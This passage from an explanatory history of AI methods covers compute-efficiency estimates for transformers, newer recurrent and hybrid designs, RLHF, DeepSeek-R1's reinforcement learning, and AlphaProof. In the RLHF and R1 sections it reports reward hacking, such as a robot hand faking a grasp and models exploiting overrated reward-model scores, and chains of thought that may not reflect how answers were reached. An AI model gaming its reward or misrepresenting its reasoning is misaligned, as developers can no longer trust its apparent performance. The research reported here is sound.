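The best figure to cite is 9.6-fold, from the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, which is later than the preprint. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 23% of the 22,000-fold total, and the preprint's figure is about 20%. Either share of nine years is around two years of progress, so the summary "nearly two years" still holds. The 60-fold figure does not belong with these estimates. It traces back to Hernandez and Brown, who found that a transformer matched a particular 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. Ho's team quoted that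 result as an illustration, and one version of Gundlach's paper then credited them with an estimate of 60.

Ho's team also broke down the predicted improvement between particular models. More weights and more text accounted for about 93% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer language model to GPT-3, and about 90% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to GPT-3. By this measure, the transformer helped, but much less than scale did.

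However, Ho's preferred formula assumes that every architecture benefits from extra weights and text at the same rate, so it counts as gains from scaling some improvements that an LSTM might never have achieved from the same increase. The team also tried formulas in which the rate could change over time. These predicted the data almost as well, so the published results could not show which assumption was right. Ho and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too low if the transformer was what allowed developers to use so much compute productively.

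### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT and Olin College, tested the assumption by training their own networks. They published their results in November 2025 and have since revised them.

The experiments started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights and swapped one part at a time for its older equivalent. The gain from each modern part is the extra compute the older version needed to reach the same loss.

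| Newer part | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The sine and cosine waves of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

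These gains don't simply multiply. The team built a "retro" transformer with older versions of the normalisation, position encoding, nonlinear function and schedule. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33 times. The newer parts work well together, so removing one from a modern network reduces efficiency more than adding it to an older network would increase it. Studies that test improvements separately and multiply the results therefore tend to overstate progress.

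Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, measured at a loss of 5.3. The team estimated from other papers that improvements it had not tested added less than another tenfold. Together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. At a lower loss of 4.4, which requires larger networks, the gain over the LSTM had risen from 7.9 to 29. The team fitted a curve to each architecture, in which C is training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove:

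Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Ten times the compute removes 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. An LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times, so the transformer's advantage in compute grows about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in its own compute.

By contrast, the curves for the modern and retro transformers were almost parallel, as were those for Adam and plain gradient descent, so the gain from each improvement was about the same at every scale tested. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classes the transformer as an advance whose value depends on compute.

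Gundlach's team then extended the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, where the total gain from all sources was 3,360-fold. Moving from an LSTM to a transformer trained on Kaplan's recipe gave a 352-fold gain, and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and text gave another 3.7-fold. The remaining factor of about 2.6 roughly matches the combined effect of the twofold gain the team estimated for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and the 1.33-fold gain from newer parts.

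Because gains multiply, a fair way to divide the total is by logarithms. If one improvement doubles efficiency and another raises it eightfold, for example, the first supplied one of the four doublings and the second supplied three. The share of the two largest changes is:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12 = 0.88

The transformer supplied 72% of the gain in efficiency and the Chinchilla correction 16%, for a total of 88%. These shares cover only progress in methods, not the growth in compute, which Ho's team put at roughly a millionfold over the same years.

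This result changes the estimate of how much of GPT-3's success came from the transformer. At 2017 levels of compute, switching to the transformer was equivalent to perhaps a tenfold increase in compute. At GPT-3's level, it may have been equivalent to an increase of hundreds or thousands of times. We therefore can't fully separate the contributions of architecture and scale, because much of the transformer's value came from making better use of scale. An LSTM with GPT-3's compute would have improved on earlier LSTMs, but by less than Ho's formula assumes.

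### How far to trust the estimate

The measured part of Gundlach's result is solid, but the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. At a loss of 4.4, a network typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1.2%, so these were very poor language models. Judging by their size and training text, the largest runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 estimate is for around 10²² operations, some 50,000 times as many.

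Small errors in the slope of a curve matter a great deal over such a distance. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit correct at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When the curves could also shift at that point, the range widened to between 17 and 2.16 million. An earlier version of the paper had put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the progress in all these variants, which makes that conclusion more reliable than any of the figures.

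The comparison also depends on how good the LSTM was. Gundlach's team used a single-layer LSTM with settings based on the best work from before the transformer, and found that a two-layer version did worse. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap, as better training techniques did in Chen and colleagues' translation tests. But the networks trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's results suggest that longer passages would have favoured the transformer.

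Compute-equivalent gain also counts operations, not the time they take, so Ho's and Gundlach's estimates both leave out the time saved by the transformer's parallel training. That saving may have mattered as much to OpenAI as the number of operations.

Finally, the measured rate of progress depends on which earlier method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A steady upward trend in "algorithmic progress" can therefore be the continuing effect of one invention from 2017 as compute increases, rather than the result of a series of new ideas.

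### Whether another design would have worked

These experiments used an older LSTM, and recurrent networks have improved since. Newer designs no longer have to process a training text in order. They include state-space models, the best known being Mamba (2023), and xLSTM (2024), from the group around LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter.

These networks update their memory by a rule much like the LSTM's, with a gate f for old content and a gate i for new. But their gates depend only on the incoming tokens, not on the network's previous output, so a program can compute them all in advance. After the fifth token, for instance, the third token's contribution to the memory is its new content multiplied by i₃ × f₄ × f₅. The program can compute all such products in parallel, as it can with attention. The memory also stays the same size as the network generates text, while a transformer's store of keys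 and values grows.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with transformers in 672 training runs, using networks of 80 million to 7 billion weights and up to 2 trillion training tokens. At every level of compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss. Its advantage came from passing information between tokens in fewer operations than attention needs, so the same compute could train a larger network. As passages grew longer, attention used a larger share of the compute, so the best size for a transformer shrank, while the best size for xLSTM stayed about the same.

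This is strong evidence against the idea that recurrent networks cannot scale. Beck's largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute and several hundred thousand times as many as Gundlach's largest. However, Hochreiter and other members of the team have an interest in the result, because they work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. The transformer they used for comparison followed the design of Llama 2, from 2023, and lacked later improvements such as mixture-of-experts layers. They also compared the networks mainly on loss, which can hide a weakness in particular tasks.

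Fixed-size memories are known to be weak at retrieval. Suppose a text lists 10,000 names with phone numbers and ends with one of the names. A transformer stores a key and a value for every token, so it can match the name and copy the number. A recurrent network has to compress the whole list into its memory before it reaches the name it has to look up. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found this pattern in models with linear attention, the simplified form without softmax. They performed about as well as models with full attention on most tasks but worse on retrieval.

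Developers have responded with hybrids, which keep full attention in a few layers and use layers that need less compute for the rest. The models in *Every Attention Matters* have one full-attention layer after every four or seven linear ones. In the paper's fitted scaling curves, the hybrids reached a lower loss than a pure transformer for the same compute, and the version with seven linear layers did well when compute was high. In that version, only one layer in eight stores keys and values for the whole text, so long inputs need a little over an eighth of the memory they would need in a pure transformer.

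*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) surveys this research and describes a controlled comparison at 8 billion weights, in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both a pure transformer and a network without attention. It also cites a model with hundreds of billions of weights and one full-attention layer for every seven linear ones, so hybrids have now been built at GPT-3's scale. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), which converts existing transformers into hybrids, warns that performance may suffer if the conversion replaces the wrong layers.

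Some companies go further and argue that AI needs to replace the transformer. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the start-up Pathway, says in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that transformers are poorly suited to learning from experience. But the model Pathway is promoting has 150 million weights, only slightly more than the first GPT, so it is not yet evidence about large-scale training.

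The transformer was therefore not the only design that could have supported models like GPT-3. Such a model needs a network that can train on many tokens in parallel and improve reliably with more compute, and several designs now do both. But they appeared six years or more after the transformer and borrowed heavily from it. xLSTM, for instance, alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, where a transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers. None of these designs existed in 2020, and the LSTMs that OpenAI could have used then made poor use of long texts. The strongest alternatives at large scale still contain some full attention, which suggests that direct access to earlier tokens is harder to replace than the rest of the 2017 design.

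## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning applied to language models

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but the continuation was not always what the user wanted. Given a homework question, for instance, it might write more homework questions instead of an answer. Reinforcement learning could train a model on the quality of a whole answer instead of on each next token. But it needed a reward, and no program could score a summary or a piece of advice the way one can score a finished game of Go.

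### Learning a reward from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind got round this problem by training a second network to predict people's judgements. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The second network, called a reward model, gave each clip a score r, and the scores implied a probability for the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

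If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusted the scores to raise the predicted probability of the choices people actually made. The agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the scores as its reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill hard to specify in a formula.

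OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI had also used for its Dota 2 program. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way.

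A reward model's score is a less reliable target than a win at Go. The rules of Go define winning, so a program rewarded for winning is rewarded for exactly what its designers want. A reward model only estimates what people would choose, and some of its estimates are too high. Training favours the answers with the highest scores, including those the reward model overrates, much as DQN's update favoured actions whose values noise had inflated. Christiano's team saw a version of this when a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Researchers call this reward hacking.

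In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the problem develops. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to copy its judgements. As they optimised answers against a small model, the scores it gave kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. Developers can delay the fall by penalising a language model for moving far from its starting point, as InstructGPT's training did, but they can't run this kind of training for as long as AlphaGo Zero played Go.

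### Chain of thought and verifiable rewards

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to give the answer to a long calculation immediately, it has only one pass through its layers to compute it. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, gives it more passes and lets later ones use earlier results. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the input raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

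Developers could improve on this by fine-tuning models on reasoning written by people. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such examples are slow to collect and limit a model to human ways of solving a problem. DeepMind had moved from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero for the same reasons.

The alternative is a verifiable reward, computed by an automatic check. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. Because there is no reward model, training cannot exploit answers that a reward model would overrate. But the check ignores the chain of thought, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as a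 correct one.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought. One of the tests it reported was the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when it used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers.

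The announcement also showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of both the compute used for reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it grows with the length of the model's chain of thought. The charts had no numbers on their compute axes, and OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. It showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Outsiders could not tell whether o1 used anything like AlphaGo's tree search.

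### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results, along with the weights of its models. The company started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a transformer pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for following this format.

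DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward r with the average for the group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 four times and is right once. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

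| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes every token of the first answer, including its chain of thought, more likely, and every token of the other answers less likely. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

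Two further terms keep the updates from going too far. The first multiplies the advantage by the ratio of an answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, but stops counting increases in the ratio above a limit. With a limit of 1.2, which is common in PPO, raising the first answer's probability by 20% increases the objective from 1.73 to 2.08, and raising it further adds nothing. The second term is a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

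The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The model therefore wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it had found that long training with them led to reward hacking.

In the *Nature* version, published in September 2025, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The first preprint, from January, gave the single-answer figure as 71.0%, so a source that cites either figure may be quoting DeepSeek correctly.

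The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. The model also checked its work and tried alternative solutions more often. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues highlight an "aha moment", when the model began to write "wait" much more often before going back over a step. The behaviour wasn't wholly new, since Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found similar self-correction in the answers of DeepSeek-V3 Base before any reinforcement learning. They also showed that GRPO penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, because it divides each answer's update by its length. This may explain some of the growth in length.

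### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages. The scores below come from the *Nature* paper. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
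|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning V3 Base on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on selected answers and general text | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable and learned rewards | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

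The two kinds of reward improved different benchmark scores. Verifiable rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points between Dev1 and Dev2 but barely changed AlpacaEval. The last stage added learned rewards and raised AlpacaEval by over 25 points, while AIME rose by less than two. Guo and colleagues call the improvement in programming at that stage marginal, though the model's rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, rose by 283 points.

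DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), updated to cover R1, attributes the order of the stages to the same concern, explaining that training with verifiable rewards first made the reasoning skills robust enough to withstand a less reliable reward. The "human" preferences were also mostly indirect. DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the reward model for helpfulness, so the high AlpacaEval score partly reflects training to match a language model's preferences.

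### How much reasoning models owe to AlphaGo

R1-Zero's training has much in common with AlphaGo's. The model learned from its own attempts, an exact check scored them, and nobody showed it how to reason. Its update rule is also close to the one DeepMind used for self-play in 2016, except that it uses the advantage instead of the game's result. Both are forms of policy gradient, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992, so the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other.

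Both kinds of system also perform better when they use more computation on a decision. In his anniversary article of March 2026, Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He adds that Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". He is in a position to know, but he does not name the techniques, and he has an obvious interest in presenting DeepMind's history as continuous.

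R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but its training was more like the self-play stage of the original AlphaGo.

| | AlphaGo's self-play stage (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Network that imitated human games | Random weights | Model pretrained on text |
| New experience | Games against earlier versions | Games against itself | Attempts at problems with known answers |
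| Training signal for each move or token | Result of the whole game | Search results for that position | Result of the whole answer, compared with the group |
| Tree search in training | No | Yes | No |

R1-Zero's training resembles the self-play stage of the original AlphaGo, which contributed relatively little to that system. It had no counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's policy improvement, in which the network learned from the better moves that tree search found. It also lacked the value network that PPO uses to estimate how well a partial answer will score, and used the group average instead.

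DeepSeek tried tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Its January 2025 preprint reports that the team divided answers into steps, searched over them with the help of a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. Search with an existing value model improved answers, but it didn't produce the repeated improvement that AlphaGo Zero had achieved. The preprint gives two reasons. First, the search space was far too large. DeepSeek-V3 chooses among about 129,000 tokens, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can take roughly 10⁵¹¹⁰ forms, compared with 10³⁶⁰ lines of play in Go. Limiting the number of continuations at each step made the search settle on poor solutions. Second, the team could not train a value model that reliably judged unfinished reasoning.

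One team's few paragraphs about its own attempt are weak evidence that tree search cannot work for language. AlphaProof used tree search successfully in formal mathematics, where software checks every step. But DeepSeek's result shows that a reasoning model can match o1 on the AIME without tree search.

R1-Zero also depended on human writing much more than AlphaGo Zero did. A network with random weights would have produced meaningless strings of tokens, so every answer would have been wrong and every advantage zero, leaving it nothing to learn from, as with DQN on Montezuma's Revenge. After pretraining, V3 Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to reinforce. By DeepSeek's figures, pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning about 101,000, so the part that resembles AlphaGo used less than 4% of the total.

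People had also written the training problems and supplied the answers. A fixed set of problems becomes too easy as the model improves, unlike an opponent in self-play, which improves with it. R-Zero (2025) tries to solve this by having one copy of a model set problems for another. But it treats the second copy's most common answer as correct, so the reward can be wrong.

The game-playing programs most similar to R1 are AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which also did not use tree search. AlphaGo and R1 both learned from their own attempts, using an exact score, and AlphaGo did more than any other system to make that idea famous. But DeepSeek's algorithm itself came from PPO and human-feedback training.

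### Graepel's objection

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, thinks language models lack the part of AlphaGo that mattered most. He makes this case in "Don't be fooled—LLMs don't reason", an article for MIT Technology Review. He recently left Google DeepMind to found a company that works on machine reasoning. 机器之心's Chinese article *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises his case and the argument that followed.

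Graepel starts from Move 37. AlphaGo's policy network estimated the chance of a human professional playing it at about one in 10,000, but the search selected it after examining where it led. He compares the network to fast, intuitive thinking and the search to slow, deliberate thinking. He argues that a chain of thought only runs the intuitive process for longer, because the same network predicts each token in the same way. AlphaGo's search tree recorded every variation it had considered and its evaluation of each one. A language model keeps no such record of its hypotheses and its confidence in them, and does not separate its knowledge from how it uses that knowledge. Its explanation of an answer may also differ from how it reached the answer.

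Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the steps from chains of thought barely affected performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warns that the steps may not be linked to the final output. A step can be useful without changing the answer, for example by checking a result that is already correct. But the finding means that a sensible-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of how the model found its answer.

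Repeating a simple operation can achieve what a single use of it cannot, provided each repetition can use earlier results. Attention makes this possible in a chain of thought, which weakens the argument that such a chain is merely longer intuition. When R1-Zero tries one method, finds a contradiction and starts on another, its text serves some of the functions of a search tree, though it lacks AlphaGo's visit counts and average results.

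David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, replied that Graepel's complaints apply equally to people, who also invent explanations afterwards. Graepel answered that people reason well only with pen and paper and the discipline of the scientific method. Duvenaud responded that language models with similar tools should then count as reasoning too. Graepel comes close to conceding this, since he wants language models to propose steps and a separate judge to update an explicit record of what the system believes. He and Duvenaud therefore disagree more about whether the structure around language models has to be built in than about what the models can contribute.

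### New abilities or sharper ones

AlphaGo's Move 37 was new to experts, and a reasonable test of training on verifiable rewards is whether it also produces solutions the original model could not have found. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that so far it does not.

Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is:

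1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. (These numbers are invented.)

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

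The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems when both get enough attempts. Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion weights. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In some tests the trained model led by nearly 30 points on a single attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The reasoning in the trained model's correct answers was also fairly probable under the base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good reasoning paths more likely but adds no new ones and loses some rare ones.

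The AlphaGo team gave a similar explanation for why its self-play network was worse at guiding the search than the imitation network. In both cases, training rewarded success on a single attempt, which made the outputs less varied.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue's team checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved seven such problems on the AIME, at least five of them with a sound chain of thought. This suggests that the result was not all guesswork, but the sample is small. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because code must pass every test.

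Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a stricter measure that counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME even at high k. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on that model's accuracy.

The most direct challenge is *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, pass@128 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model had learned from R1's answers, which may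 have given it skills that an ordinary base model lacks.

Even Yue's team accepts that copying a stronger model's answers in this way, known as distillation, can add new reasoning patterns. In DeepSeek's January preprint, a 32-billion-weight model trained only by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the same model fine-tuned on R1's answers scored 72.6%.

Other experiments suggest that some gains come from abilities the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. The effect largely disappeared in models from other families. Much of the research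 on both sides, including most of Yue's tests, uses Qwen models, so the results may apply less widely than they appear to.

Whether a model can discover something new also depends on how training handles problems the model never solves. With plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from them. If its chance of success is 1 in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues (2025) start the model partway through a known solution and reveal less of it as the model improves. A similar approach had helped with Montezuma's Revenge. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues, arguing from this kind of staged training that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

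The two sides also disagree about what counts as new. AlphaGo's imitation network gave Move 37 a probability of one in 10,000, so 10,000 samples from that network alone would probably have included the move, which pass@k with k = 10,000 would count as a success. But the network had no way to tell that the move was good. Similarly, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right.

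Small improvements also multiply over long tasks. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct decisions in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 70% to 95%. The base model then succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, which gives it a 56% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024). If the solution needs 100 decisions, the base model would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts, while the trained model would succeed about once in 170. Yue's results are good evidence that early training of this kind mostly sharpened existing abilities on short problems, but they do not show that the gain from sharpening remains minor on long ones.

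### How the gains scale

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta and usually known by the name of its training recipe, ScaleRL, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how accuracy rises with training. The team fitted this curve, in which C is the compute used for reinforcement learning:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

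R₀ is the accuracy at the start, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute that brings accuracy halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours, accuracy reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. Pretraining loss, by contrast, followed a power law over many orders of magnitude.

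Most of the details the team varied, such as how it averaged and normalised the updates, affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling more than the ceiling itself. However, calculating the final layer's output with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well. That makes the method useful for planning, though this was an extrapolation by a factor of two, compared with a factor of one hundred before GPT-3. The ceiling also applies to only one set of problems, so a model that levels off there may still be improving on harder ones.

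Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI, drew a less encouraging conclusion from OpenAI's charts for o1. He estimated that it took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the improvement from 100 times as much test-time compute. One reason may be that a model gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correct answer for every token, whereas R1-Zero could write 30,000 tokens and be graded only once, as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning was a small part of the total compute used for R1-Zero. Once it takes up a large share of a developer's compute, further hundredfold increases are much harder to achieve.

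Reinforcement learning doesn't use up the supply of human text. Genewein and colleagues expect that data AI systems generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of good text. Guo and colleagues say this kind of training requires hard questions, enough compute and a reliable verifier. Nobody yet knows how to build a reliable verifier for essays, business decisions or most scientific hypotheses.

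## AlphaProof, 2024 to 2025: AlphaZero's method applied to mathematical proof

DeepSeek's team could not make AlphaGo-style tree search work for reasoning in ordinary language, but DeepMind had already made it work for mathematics by using a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Its system, AlphaProof, combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

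### Proof as a game

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and previously proved theorems. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), describes proving a theorem as an interactive game. The state of the game is a list of known facts and of goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a command that changes this list, and the player wins when no goals remain.

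Take the theorem that if n is odd, then n + 1 is even. An odd number has the form 2k + 1 and an even number has the form m + m, where k and m are whole numbers. Two moves prove it:

| Known facts | Goal | Move |
|---|---|---|
| n is odd | n + 1 is even | Use the definition of "odd" to write n as 2k + 1 |
| n = 2k + 1 | n + 1 is even | Offer k + 1 as the value of m |
| n = 2k + 1 | None | – |

After the second move, Lean confirms that (2k + 1) + 1 equals (k + 1) + (k + 1), and the game is over. If the player had offered k instead, Lean would have rejected the move, because 2k + 2 does not equal 2k.

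This game has an exact outcome, and a computer can play it quickly, but it lacks the short, fixed list of actions AlphaZero had in board games. A tactic is a piece of text, and in the second move the player could have offered any expression. AlphaProof's language model therefore proposes a few plausible steps, much as AlphaGo's policy network narrowed 250 legal moves to a handful.

The search tree also needed a change, because some tactics replace one goal with several. A proof by induction, for example, has to show that a statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), a reader's notes on a post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that AlphaProof gives such a step the value of its hardest subgoal. If the first part looks easy and the second looks hopeless, the whole induction gets the second part's low value.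 Similarly, a move in Go is only as good as the position after the opponent's best reply.

### Training on translated problems

AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength. Theorem proving has no opponent, so DeepMind needed many problems of varying difficulty instead. People had written relatively little mathematics in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, about 80 for each original problem. The translations did not have to be perfect, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

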